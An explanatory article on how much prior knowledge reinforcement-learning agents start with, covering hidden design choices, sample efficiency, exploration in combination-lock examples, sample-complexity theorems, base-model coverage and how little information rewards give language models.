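# Learning from scratch or from existing knowledge in reinforcement learning

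## What does it mean to learn from scratch?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting. The agent tries something and receives a numerical score for the result, and the training procedure makes actions that earned high scores more likely. Nobody supplies the right answers. Researchers have used RL to train programs that play Go and video games, robots that walk and, more recently, language models that write software. An agent that starts with no knowledge may need thousands of times more practice than a person, but some of the strongest game-playing programs learned without human games to copy. Researchers disagree about how much an agent should know before it begins, partly because agents said to learn "from scratch" start with more than the phrase suggests.

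### Fetching a cup

Suppose a robot arm has to bring a cup from a table to someone's hand. The state is what its camera and joint sensors register at a given moment. (Strictly, this is only an observation, and part of the true state, such as whether the cup is full, may stay hidden. Murphy notes in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that people often simplify by assuming that the observation reveals the whole state.) An action is a command to the motors. It changes the scene, and the arm then receives the next state and a reward, such as 1 if the cup has reached the hand and 0 otherwise. An episode is one complete attempt, from the arm's starting position until the cup reaches the hand, the cup falls or time runs out.

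The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and learning means changing those weights.

Reward is immediate, and for most of the episode it is zero, so the agent also needs some measure of how well things are going. That measure is value: the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards if it keeps to its policy. In symbols,

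V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ],

where s and a are the states and actions of the episode, R is the reward, T is the last step and E is the average over everything that might happen. With the cup, value is simply the chance of success from here. Closing the gripper round the handle earns nothing, but if the policy goes on to deliver the cup 80% of the time, that state has a value of 0.8. Many algorithms also discount the future, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ for some γ just below 1. With γ at 0.99, a delivery 100 steps off counts for about 0.37.

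In most algorithms, the agent then repeatedly acts, records what happened, and uses the record to adjust its policy or value estimates. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes model-based methods, in which the agent also has a world model that predicts what an action will lead to, from model-free methods, which rely on trial and error alone.

### Experience, computing and skill

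An agent is more sample efficient when it needs less interaction with the environment to reach a given level of performance. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) measures sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples the algorithm needs to reach a fixed score on a fixed task.

An agent can use more experience than another and still train in less time. DQN, the DeepMind agent that learned Atari video games from the screen in 2015, trained on 200 million frames per game, which is about 39 days of play at the console's 60 frames a second. By Dorner's figures, this training took nine and a half days. DeepMind's MuZero, in 2019, trained on 20 billion frames in 12 hours. It used a hundred times the experience in about a twentieth of the time because it ran on far more powerful hardware.

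Using more frames in total does not make MuZero the less sample-efficient of the two, because it also reached a much higher level of play. Even when limited to 200 million frames, it reached a median score of 731%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. Comparing total frames is a fair test of sample efficiency only when the score is the same.

Counting samples matters because a robot arm can't produce a billion frames for \$25, as one simulator cited by Dorner could. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) models the total cost of training as proportional to (N + Nₑ) × E, where N is the size of the agent's network, Nₑ is the cost of one step of the environment in the same units, and E is the number of interactions. In a fast simulator, Nₑ is close to zero and the network accounts for nearly all of the cost. With a real arm, real cups and a paid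 attendant, Nₑ is much larger than N, so the only way to save much is to reduce E.

Whether it is better to use a pretrained network or learn from scratch depends on whether data, computing or final accuracy matters most. *An Evaluation of Tabular Foundation Models as Training-Free World Models* (Lee, Takase and Farahat, November 2026) tested a network that others had pretrained on tables of data. The network had to predict the next state of simulated robots and other physical systems from a limited set of examples, with no further training. In almost all settings, it was more accurate than networks that learned from scratch on the same examples. But it ran about a thousand times slower than one of those networks, and on most systems it was less accurate than networks trained on the full data. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of methods for adapting language-model agents, recommends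 that researchers report data and computing together.

### What the blank slate already contains

Learning from scratch, or *tabula rasa*, means training that starts from random network weights and uses no human examples or previously trained agents. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the standard setup in RL research, usually on a single task. The definition covers the weights and the data but leaves out much of what people decide before the first episode.

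A robot that learns from scratch to move a cup still depends on choices people make. They pick the network's architecture. Convolutional layers, the usual choice for images, respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears, so the robot needn't learn separately that a cup on the left is the same sort of thing as a cup on the right. People also pick the set of actions, and learning is far easier with actions like "move the hand two centimetres left" than with raw motor currents. They write the reward, which here requires a reliable test of whether the cup has reached its destination. They usually also provide a simulator that can return to the starting state instantly, whereas a physical arm that knocks the cup onto the floor can't resume practising until a person picks it up.

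*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) lists the choices that designers made for standard Atari agents. They shrank the game's screen from 210 × 160 colour pixels to 84 × 84 grey ones and stacked four frames together so that motion would show. They made the agent repeat each action for a fixed number of frames, clipped every reward to lie between −1 and 1, and often ended the episode when the player lost a life. Clipping changes the goal, because if every reward in a game is larger than 1, the agent learns to score often, regardless of how much each score is worth.

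Hessel and colleagues then replaced these choices with components that adapt during training. The adaptive agent stayed competitive on Atari. When they moved both versions, without retuning, to 28 simulated control tasks, the adaptive agent did much better than the one with the Atari settings. Those settings were knowledge about Atari that nobody had been counting as such.

People also choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate and discount, by trying many values. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that these choices can significantly change both final performance and sample efficiency. Published learning curves normally show only the best setting. *Sample-Efficient Automated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that researchers should count interactions from the moment they take on a new task.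 Few papers do this, although trying 50 settings for a million steps each would raise the reported total from one million steps to 50 million.

A learner can't start with nothing built in. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus treats cognition as a function of four things: innate algorithms, innate ways of representing the world, innate knowledge, and experience. He argues that a true blank slate would have no innate representations or knowledge, and almost no innate algorithms. It would still need some built-in assumptions because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that any two learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. An algorithm beats chance on some problems only because its assumptions suit them.

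### From random weights to pretrained models

Since every agent starts with something, it is more useful to ask how much. The table runs roughly from least to most.

| System | What it has before its first action |
|---|---|
| DQN on Atari | Random weights; a processed screen, the score and the joystick moves |
| AlphaZero (chess, Go, shogi) | Random weights; the rules of the game and a procedure for searching ahead |
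| AlphaGo (2016) | Weights trained to imitate human games of Go; the rules and the search |
| Language-model coding agent | Weights pretrained on a vast body of human text and code |

The systems in the first two rows both start from random weights, but one has more built-in knowledge than the other. Marcus points out that DeepMind's programmers gave AlphaZero the rules of the game, a game-specific representation and tree search, while the Atari system had none of these. The ordering is also not strict at the other end, because AlphaGo's starting network contained a lot of knowledge about Go and nothing else, while a language model contains a little about nearly everything.

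*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) observes that learning from scratch is the norm in research papers but uncommon in large projects. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained for ten months while its engineers kept changing the code, and they carried over the old weights after each change instead of restarting. The OpenAI team that taught a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube also started most new policies from old ones.

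Prior knowledge, meaning anything that favours some behaviours or hypotheses before the agent has acted in the task, comes from three places:

- **Structure that designers build in.** This includes the architecture, the rules, the search procedure, and the choice of actions and rewards. Its price is engineering time, and it may not suit the next task.
- **Human data.** Recorded games, demonstrations of a person fetching cups, and the text behind a language model all belong here. It carries what people know, and their habits along with it.
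- **Earlier agents.** Their weights, policies or logged experience can start off a new agent. Trial and error produced that knowledge, possibly with no human example anywhere in the chain.

Most strong systems combine learning from scratch with existing knowledge. AlphaGo started with human games and a hand-built search, then improved through RL. The distinction still matters because an agent can learn without human data and still not learn from scratch, for example if it inherits the weights of an earlier self-taught agent. According to Xie and colleagues, one stage mostly passes good representations and reusable skills to the next. For the robot, these might be a network that already picks out cups in an image, or a ready-made grasp.

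### Who pays for the earlier experience?

A prior reduces the experience an agent needs in a new task by drawing on experience from an earlier stage, but researchers usually count only the samples from the new task.

People rarely learn a skill independently of everything they learned before. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* gives the example of someone who knows several programming languages and picks up another one quickly. A twenty-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, or about 25 billion frames at Atari's frame rate, which is more than the 20 billion MuZero used on a game. Evolution had also shaped the brain before any of that experience. But hardly any of the person's frames were of the game in question, so it is hard to make a fair comparison with an agent that spent all of its frames practising that game.

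Machines can also do much of their learning before they encounter a new task. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes meta-learning, in which a network trains on a broad mixture of tasks and acquires what amounts to a prior over tasks, so it solves unseen ones faster. The new tasks seem to require little training because the network has already trained extensively on the mixture.

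The accounting is simple enough to write down. If the earlier stage used P samples, n later tasks or agents make use of it, and each needs m samples of its own, then the full cost of each is

P/n + m.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a teacher agent for 400 million frames on each of ten Atari games, then used its policy and some of its data to train a new agent on the same game. With their best method, the new agent passed the teacher's score within 10 million frames. A similar agent that started from scratch reached only about 0.39, on a scale where random play is 0 and the teacher's score is 1. Here P is 400 million and m is 10 million, and P can also serve as a rough estimate of the frames needed to reach the teacher's score from scratch.

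| New agents that reuse the teacher | Frames per new agent, with the teacher counted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 410 million |
| 2 | 210 million |
| 10 | 50 million |
| 100 | 14 million |

When the teacher's training is counted, using the prior for a single new agent takes slightly more training than starting over. With two agents, the prior nearly halves the total training, and with a hundred, the teacher accounts for almost none of it. A laboratory that already owns the teacher can reasonably ignore the 400 million it used to train it, but someone who wants to know how well the method learns has to include them.

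All these agents play the same game as their teacher, though. Different tasks can share learning only to the extent that they have something in common, and Jonathan Baxter quantified the benefit in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011). Suppose n tasks share a set of features that takes W weights to describe, and each task needs k further weights of its own. Then an upper bound on the examples each task requires grows as k + W/n. Ignoring constants, if W is 10,000 and k is 10, the bound is 10,010 examples for one task alone and 110 for each of a hundred tasks. The k term remains however many tasks there are, so some experience always has to come from the task itself. For the features to work on new tasks as well, the bound on the number of training tasks grows in proportion to W, so a rich prior needs a great many of them.

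In practice n is often small. *Pretraining in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Locomotion* (2025) looks for starting weights that serve several tasks, but only on one robot body, and a different body would need its own pretraining. At the other extreme, a language model's single pretraining run serves an enormous number of uses, and people tend to leave P out. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) compares two ways of improving language-model agents on 749 software tasks. In one, the agent keeps a record of its attempts in its input, and further training then moves the lessons into its weights. This solved 51.4% of the tasks, against 17.7% for PPO, a standard RL algorithm, and used 9.6 times fewer environment samples. The result is informative as a comparison of the two methods, but it doesn't measure how much experience it takes to learn to fix software, because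 the sample count leaves out the text used in pretraining.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and how much the tasks differ from those it practised on. Without those controls, he argues, developers can reach any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or data. For a fair test, he says, the contestants should start with similar priors and get similar amounts of practice. A comparison between an adult and a randomly initialised network doesn't meet this standard, because the adult starts with far more prior knowledge.

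## Why can trial and error need so many attempts?

Small differences in how often an agent picks the right action multiply over a long task. An adult's head start over a randomly initialised network can therefore matter more than any amount of faster hardware. A combination lock shows how large the effect can be.

### A lock with twenty moves

Suppose a lock opens after 20 correct moves in a row, and each move has 4 possible actions. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the lock opens at the end and 0 otherwise, and a wrong move looks the same as a right one. This is an extreme case of sparse reward, meaning reward that comes rarely, often only when the task is done.

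An agent that picks moves at random succeeds with probability (1/4)²⁰, so it needs an average of 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, independent attempts. A simulator that runs a million attempts a second would need about 13 days, or more than 36,000 years for a lock with 30 moves.

Learning can't speed up the search before the first success, because every attempt until then gets a reward of zero. An agent that never repeats a failed combination only halves the average number of attempts, to about 550 billion.

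Prior knowledge changes the number of attempts far more. If a prior assigns probability p to the right action at each of the 20 moves, the average number of attempts is 1/p²⁰.

| Chance of the right action at each move | Average attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.25 (no knowledge) | 1.1 trillion |
| 0.5 | 1 million |
| 0.9 | 8 |
| 0.01 (a wrong prior) | 10⁴⁰ |

A vague hunch that raises the chance of the right action from 0.25 to 0.5 at each of the 20 moves cuts the average number of attempts by a factor of about a million. A wrong prior can do damage on the same scale, even if it is wrong at only one move. If the prior gives the right action a chance of 0.9 at 19 moves and 0.01 at the other, the agent needs about 740 attempts on average, compared with 8 if the chance is 0.9 at all 20. If the prior gives the right action no chance at even one move, the agent never opens the lock.

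Feedback can reduce the number of attempts as much as a good prior can. Suppose the lock buzzes at the first wrong move and the agent then starts again. The agent can fail at most three times on each move, since after three buzzes only one action remains. It therefore fails at most 60 times over the 20 moves and opens the lock by the 61st attempt. The agent has to remember which actions caused a buzz, because one that kept guessing at random would still need a trillion attempts. Designers sometimes add intermediate rewards by hand to provide this kind of feedback, a technique called reward shaping.

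### Random and directed exploration

In most environments, the agent can observe more than it can in the silent lock. Suppose a wrong move leads into a side corridor that the agent can tell apart from the main one. The side corridor lasts for the remaining moves and never gives a reward, but the agent doesn't know this in advance.

The change doesn't help an agent that explores randomly, because it still has to make 20 right moves in a row by luck. Exploration means trying actions to learn what they do, as well as to collect reward. A common form of random exploration is ε-greedy, in which the agent usually takes the action it currently rates highest and takes a random one with a small probability ε. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) analyses this rule in a similar lock, using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. All the estimates stay at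 zero until the first success, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another. The lock takes up half of an episode of H steps, and with A actions the agent needs on the order of A^(H/2) episodes.

ε-greedy is a reasonable method when each episode consists of a single choice. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the reward it loses over T such choices, compared with always choosing best, grows as T^(2/3), whereas better methods manage √T. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 against 1,000 after a million choices. In a combination lock, the loss becomes exponential in the number of steps.

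Directed exploration uses a record of what the agent has already tried. The lock with a visible corridor has 39 distinct situations, 20 on the main path and 19 off it. With 4 actions in each, there are 156 situation-action pairs to try. If the lock always responds the same way, an agent that heads for an untried pair in every episode will try them all within 156 episodes.

Many algorithms achieve this through optimism, which *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis* (Grześ, 2010) describes as treating unknown actions as the best possible ones. The agent therefore goes where it knows least, and either finds the reward or learns that it isn't there. With high probability, such an algorithm acts near-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps. A polynomial number grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as H³, while an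 exponential number multiplies with each step added to the task.

Two sets of experiments used harder versions of the lock. In *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019), each level had two live states and a dead one, with random transitions. With 20 levels, uniform exploration had about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the reward, as it would with an even chance of surviving each level. DQN, the Atari algorithm, did best there with almost no random exploration. In *PC-PG* (2020), an agent had to choose between two locks, one with a reward of 5 at the end and the other with 2, with no sign of which was which. An agent could fail by opening the lock with the smaller reward and never going back to try the other. The paper's directed method succeeded in every repetition at every length tested.

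None of this helps an agent facing the silent lock. Directed exploration depends on the agent recognising where it has and hasn't been, but in that lock a failed attempt looks the same to the agent as a successful one until the end.

### The best possible guarantee in a finite problem

Theorists have worked out how much experience the best algorithm needs when the problem is finite. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an optimistic algorithm can find a policy within ε of the best one using about

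S A H³ / ε²

episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. (This ε is the permitted shortfall in total reward, unrelated to the ε in ε-greedy.) Since each episode has H steps, the count in single steps is SAH⁴/ε². The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

The guarantee applies when there are finitely many states and actions, each episode has a fixed length of H steps, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the total reward per episode can reach H. The environment's rules may change from step to step. The algorithm succeeds with high probability for every ε greater than 0 and up to H.

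The rate is also minimax-optimal, meaning that for any algorithm, some problem of the given size requires that much experience, up to the omitted factors. Earlier algorithms matched the rate only after a long initial period. UCBVI, for example, needed S³AH³ episodes before its guarantee became optimal, which is 32 trillion for 1,000 states, 4 actions and 20 steps. Zhang and colleagues removed that requirement. They also note that even with a simulator that let it jump to any state, no algorithm could improve on the order of the bound.

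For the lock with a visible corridor, S is 2 at each step, because the agent is either on the path or off it. With A = 4, H = 20 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 256,000 episodes. This is far more than the 156 episodes above because the guarantee also covers environments with random transitions and rewards, where the agent must repeat each action many times. It is still only about one four-millionth of 4²⁰. If the lock doubles in length, the formula's result grows eightfold, while the number of attempts needed by random guessing rises from about 10¹² to about 10²⁴.

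### When no state comes back

The bound is proportional to the number of states, so it is too large to be useful when states are images. Even the shrunken grey Atari screen, with 256 levels per pixel, allows about 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ different images. Most of them never occur in a game, but an agent that treats every distinct screen as a new state will rarely see the same state twice, and it can't apply what it learned about one state to another. Robots have the same difficulty even without cameras. Grześ points out that the state space grows exponentially with the number of features used to describe it. Ten sensors with ten possible readings each make ten billion states.

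An agent in such an environment has to generalise, so it must assume that some states resemble others in ways that matter. Theorists usually express this assumption through features, a list of d numbers that describes each state and action. In a favourable case, the number of features replaces the number of states in the bound. Steier (2026), in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a rate of d³H⁴/ε² when rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. The power of H rises from 3 to 4 because states that share features also share estimation errors. The rate no longer depends on the number of possible screens, but it can still be large. With 10 features, 20 steps and ε = 1, it is already 160 million episodes before constants. Steier also warns that features from an arbitrary deep network may violate the assumption, and the bound would then give false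 confidence.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that an agent can need exponentially many attempts even when its features look good by a natural standard. Their proof uses a branching tree, similar to the lock, in which the agent turns left or right at each level and only one end state gives a reward.

Suppose each end state has a list of d numbers, its features, such that the dot product of any list with itself is about 1 and with any other list is within δ of 0. Random lists work if d is on the order of H/δ². A linear formula that uses the rewarding state's features as its weights then predicts the value of every end state to within about δ. But the agent can't write down this formula until it knows which state gives the reward, and it can learn almost nothing about that from the features of the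 other states.

Their first theorem makes this precise. Even if linear functions of the features predict the value of every policy to within δ, where δ is at least on the order of √(H/d), any algorithm needs on the order of

min{ S, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16) }

episodes to find a policy within ½ of optimal with probability 0.9, when the maximum total reward is 1. A second theorem gives the same bound when the features approximately predict each transition probability and reward. The third concerns features from which a linear rule selects the best action without error and with a clear margin. Even then, the agent may need on the order of min{2^H, 2^d} episodes to come within ¼ of optimal.

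All three results hold even if the agent already knows where every action leads, because it still doesn't know where the reward is.

These theorems describe the worst case, and few practical tasks have a single reward with no clues to where it is. The theorems also don't apply when the features are accurate enough. Du and colleagues cite an earlier result that the agent needs only polynomially many samples if the features predict the optimal values exactly and the environment is deterministic. They left open whether exact prediction suffices in general. They also found an exponential gap between RL and imitation. Under the conditions of the third theorem, an agent that can watch an expert needs only polynomially many examples, and for the lock, one recording of someone opening it replaces the trillion attempts.

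### What a base model contributes

Before RL, a pretrained language model, called the base model, already gives some probability to each possible response. This is its prior over whole answers, and theorists use the word "coverage" for how much of that probability falls on good responses.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure coverage with a ratio. For each prompt x and response y, divide the probability that the target policy gives the response by the probability that the base model gives it, then take the largest value:

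C = max over x, y of π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x).

A low C means good coverage. If the target policy opens the 20-move lock every time, a base model with a 0.9 chance of each right move has C ≈ 8, and one with a 0.5 chance has C ≈ 1 million. These are the same numbers as in the table, since C is roughly how many responses one must draw from the base model before a good one turns up. (In the paper, the target policy also pays a penalty for moving away from the base model. This caps C at exp(R/β), where R is the range of the reward and β the strength of the penalty.)

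The paper separately counts how many responses the algorithm needs someone to score and how many it has to generate. The first count measures its data efficiency. If the reward is a linear function of d features, good coverage is unnecessary for data efficiency, because an existing algorithm called XPO needs on the order of d²/ε² scores whatever the coverage is. This is like solving d equations in d unknowns. Once the algorithm has scores for enough sufficiently different responses, it can estimate each feature's weight and predict the remaining scores.

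Generating those responses is another matter. The paper's lower bound says that any algorithm in its framework must either ask for scores on at least an eighth of all possible responses or generate at least on the order of

min{ exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C }

responses. The proof hides a single good response that the base model rarely produces. The algorithm can search blindly through possible settings of the model's weights, which takes exponentially long in d, or it can keep drawing from the base model about C times until the response appears. So poor coverage costs running time even when it needn't cost scores.

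The distinction between generating responses and scoring them matters when a score comes from a person or a slow proof checker. Foster and colleagues designed SpannerSampling, an algorithm that generates many responses and, in its first phase, requests scores only for those whose features differ enough from what it has already scored. The number of scores it needs doesn't depend on coverage, and the number of responses it generates is polynomial in C. Simpler methods score every response they generate, so poor coverage increases both numbers.

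Coverage can also look much better when measured one step at a time. If a base model has a 0.5 chance of making each right move, the ratio is only 2 at each step, even though it is a million for the whole sequence. The paper gives a second algorithm that needs an amount of work that depends on the ratio per step, but it must be able to return to partly finished responses, and the best policy must have a particular linear form at each step. Most of the paper's guarantees have a similar restriction, because they describe models in which training changes only a last linear layer. The lower bound applies to algorithms that learn about responses only by sampling them.

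Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, found a result similar to the buzzing lock example. They studied linear models with one correct response per prompt and compared rewards for the final answer with rewards that check each token, the unit of text a model generates. If the base model gives a correct response probability α, the number of final-answer rewards needed grows in proportion to 1/α. When the base model does little better than random guessing, that number can be exponential in the length of the response. With a check after each token, it grows only linearly with length and, at worst, linearly with the number of choices per token. For a response of 20 tokens with 4 choices each, this can reduce the number from 4²⁰, about a trillion, to something on the order of 4 × 20, or 80. Experiments are needed to find out how far RL takes real language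 models beyond their base models.

### How pretraining supplies coverage

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, without information about which responses will later earn reward. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain why pretraining can still produce good coverage of those responses.

The paper uses a less strict measure than the largest ratio, called the coverage profile. This is the share of responses drawn from the data to which the model gives less than 1/N of their probability in the data. The paper proves that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for the success of Best-of-N, a procedure that generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

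Cross-entropy, the usual measure of pretraining, averages a penalty that grows as the model gives a response less probability, so a few responses can dominate it. Suppose that a correct answer appears once in a thousand examples and the model trains on 500. There is a 61% chance that the answer never appears in its training data, and if the model then gives it zero probability, the cross-entropy is infinite. The coverage profile counts this as a loss of only 0.1%, the share of responses that the model missed.

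The main theorem generalises this example. A model that gives far too little probability to many responses incurs a penalty of at least about log N on each one in the training data, so training would have selected a different model. For a simple linear model with d parameters and n training examples, the share of badly covered responses falls roughly as d/n, with at most a logarithmic dependence on response length, while the average error over the whole response can be as large as H/(4n), which doubles when responses become twice as long. In this sense, coverage improves faster than cross-entropy.

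Small experiments on a graph-reasoning task agreed with the theory. The average error, measured by cross-entropy, kept falling during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage was the better predictor of whether N attempts would include a success. A laboratory that picks the checkpoint with the lowest cross-entropy may therefore pick a worse starting point for RL.

The theorem requires the pretraining data to already contain good responses to the task with reasonable probability. Pretraining passes on this coverage but can't create it for a task that nobody has written about. The analysis also assumes that some model in the chosen class matches the data exactly and that prompts come from the same distribution before and after pretraining. The theorem is about Best-of-N, and Chen and colleagues say that the minimal conditions for RL itself remain unclear.

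Some RL algorithms can learn very slowly even when the base model already produces optimal responses fairly often, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues proved in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (November 2026). They studied REINFORCE, the basic method that makes rewarded responses more likely and underlies most RL for language models. In their example, it takes at most six draws from the base model, on average, to see an optimal response. But REINFORCE strengthens responses partly in proportion to how often the model produces them, so the probability of a common, fairly good response can grow faster than that of a rarer, better one. The average reward rises while the best response becomes exponentially unlikely. Training then stalls, and recovery can take exponentially many steps.

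A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent this coverage collapse, because it has to be weak enough to let the model improve. Huang and colleagues show that resetting the reference point to the latest policy at intervals helps, because a strong penalty can then keep each stage of training close to the last. For linear policies on fixed pretrained features, the base model's coverage provably governs how many samples and training steps several algorithms with such resets need. The collapse theorem uses a worst-case construction with a single prompt, so it doesn't establish how often collapse happens when people train large models.

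## How much can an agent learn from one reward?

The silent lock has 4²⁰, or 2⁴⁰, combinations, so revealing the right one gives the agent 40 bits of information. (One bit is what you learn from a fair coin flip.) A failed attempt rules out a single combination, which is worth about a trillionth of a bit. RL often improves language models a great deal within a thousand or so updates, even though the same arithmetic suggests it should be a hopelessly slow way to train them. Researchers disagree about how to reconcile the two.

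### The right answer, or only right or wrong

Let p be the pass rate, the share of an agent's attempts at a task that succeed. To keep things simple, suppose the answer is a single token and the model gives the right token probability p. If someone shows the model the right answer, as in pretraining, it gains

−log₂ p bits.

In RL, the model has to commit to an answer first, and then it learns only whether that answer was right. With probability p it succeeds and gains the same −log₂ p bits. With probability 1 − p it fails and gains −log₂(1 − p) bits, which is almost nothing if failure was likely anyway. The average is the binary entropy of p:

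H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from a right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |

The top row roughly matches an untrained model guessing from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. In that case, seeing the right answer gives the model about 92,000 times as much information as a reward does. At a pass rate of one half, both give the same amount.

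On average, seeing the right answer gives a model at least as much information as the reward does, since anyone who knows the right answer also knows whether the guess was right. The formulas appear to show the opposite when p is above one half. At p = 0.9, they give 0.15 bits for the answer and 0.47 for the reward. But the 0.47 is an average, while the model gains 0.15 bits only when its favourite answer turns out to be right. If it splits the remaining 0.1 evenly among 1,000 other answers, seeing the right answer gives it 1.47 bits on average.

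### One reward for a million tokens

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, added episode length to this comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that a token of text gives a model at most 16 bits of information at the start of pretraining. That falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 bits late in pretraining, when the model can predict most tokens fairly well from context.

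In RL, the model usually generates a whole response before it gets any reward. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per competition maths problem in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. A right-or-wrong reward at the end provides at most 1 bit, so the model gets less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that a model writes a million tokens, so it gets less than 1 bit per million. On these figures, a token of pretraining offers at least 30,000 times as much information as a token of RL on the maths problems, and at least 3 million times as much on the software tasks. Yann LeCun had already compared RL to the cherry on a cake made mostly of learning by prediction. Andrej Karpathy has likened learning from a final reward to sucking supervision through a straw.

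*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, gives a short proof of the one-bit limit for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE. These methods change a model's weights by a direction multiplied by a number called the advantage, which depends on how the reward compares with the average. The direction depends only on what the model generated, so only the advantage can carry information about which responses earn reward. If the advantage can take B different values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits about the reward, however long the response and however large the model.

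Rewards provide little information, even over a whole training run. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by RL straight from a base model, using 5.3 million episodes. At one bit per episode, the rewards total about 660 kilobytes. Pretraining, at 3 bits per token, provides as much information in fewer than 2 million tokens, or roughly a dozen novels.

### Keeping the pass rate near one half

A model can learn from a page of text about a task long before it can do the task, whereas rewards carry almost no information until it sometimes succeeds. This favours pretraining until the model's coverage is good enough for it to pass a substantial share of attempts, and then using RL. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Beren Millidge, 2026) describes "mid-training", a stage that developers now often put between the two. In this stage, the model learns to predict text that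 resembles the behaviour they want, such as records of an agent using tools, so that some attempts succeed when RL begins.

The pass rate also depends on the tasks. An agent that loses 999 games in 1,000 to a much stronger opponent gets about 0.01 bits per game, but it gets 1 bit per game against an equal opponent. Self-play provides an equal opponent because the opponent improves along with the agent. When there is no opponent, designers can use a curriculum, which gives the agent harder tasks as it improves. Both methods also keep the pass rate from getting too high. Ord points out that an agent that succeeds 99% of the time learns little from each attempt, so rewards are a slow way to make a good agent reliable.

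*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether moving the pass rate towards one half speeds up training. It used a form of GRPO, an algorithm that generates a group of responses to the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the responses in a group fail, or all succeed, their rewards don't differ and the agent has nothing to learn from them. With eight responses per group, more than 99% of groups contain both successes and failures at a pass rate of 50%, but only about 8% do at 1%.

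When only one or two of the eight attempts succeeded, the researchers restarted the model partway through a successful attempt, which gave it a head start. When six or seven succeeded, they restarted it partway through a failed one. They adjusted the restart points during training to keep the new pass rate close to 50%. On software repair tasks, a 14-billion-weight model reached the ordinary method's best score twice as fast, and a 32-billion-weight model reached roughly that level 1.55 times as fast. Some of the time saved came from replaying the first part of an attempt instead of generating it again.

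In a maths experiment, where replay had no such side benefit, the full method needed 1.92 times fewer training steps. With head starts on hard tasks but no handicaps on easy ones, it needed only 1.13 times fewer. The steps an agent wastes on tasks it can already do therefore seem to matter too, although each comparison used only one training run per method.

### How many bits does the trained model keep?

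An agent may learn much less from an episode than the one-bit limit allows. A model may likewise learn much less in pretraining than Ord's figure of 3 bits per token. Ord checks that figure by dividing the storage in GPT-4's weights, about 30 bits for each of a trillion weights, by its ten trillion training tokens. But Schulman cites experiments in which networks stored only about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, GPT-4 could have retained only 0.2 bits per token.

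One way to measure what RL adds is to restrict how much of the model it can change. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 7-billion-weight model on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school maths problems, but adjusted only 13 numbers. Fixed matrices spread the effect of those numbers across the network. The 13 numbers occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits, and training them raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written solutions, reached only 83% with 13 numbers and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

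The model made four attempts at each problem in each of three passes through the data, for a total of about 90,000 episodes. A 208-bit update can therefore hold at most an average of about 0.002 bits per episode, far below the limit of one bit.

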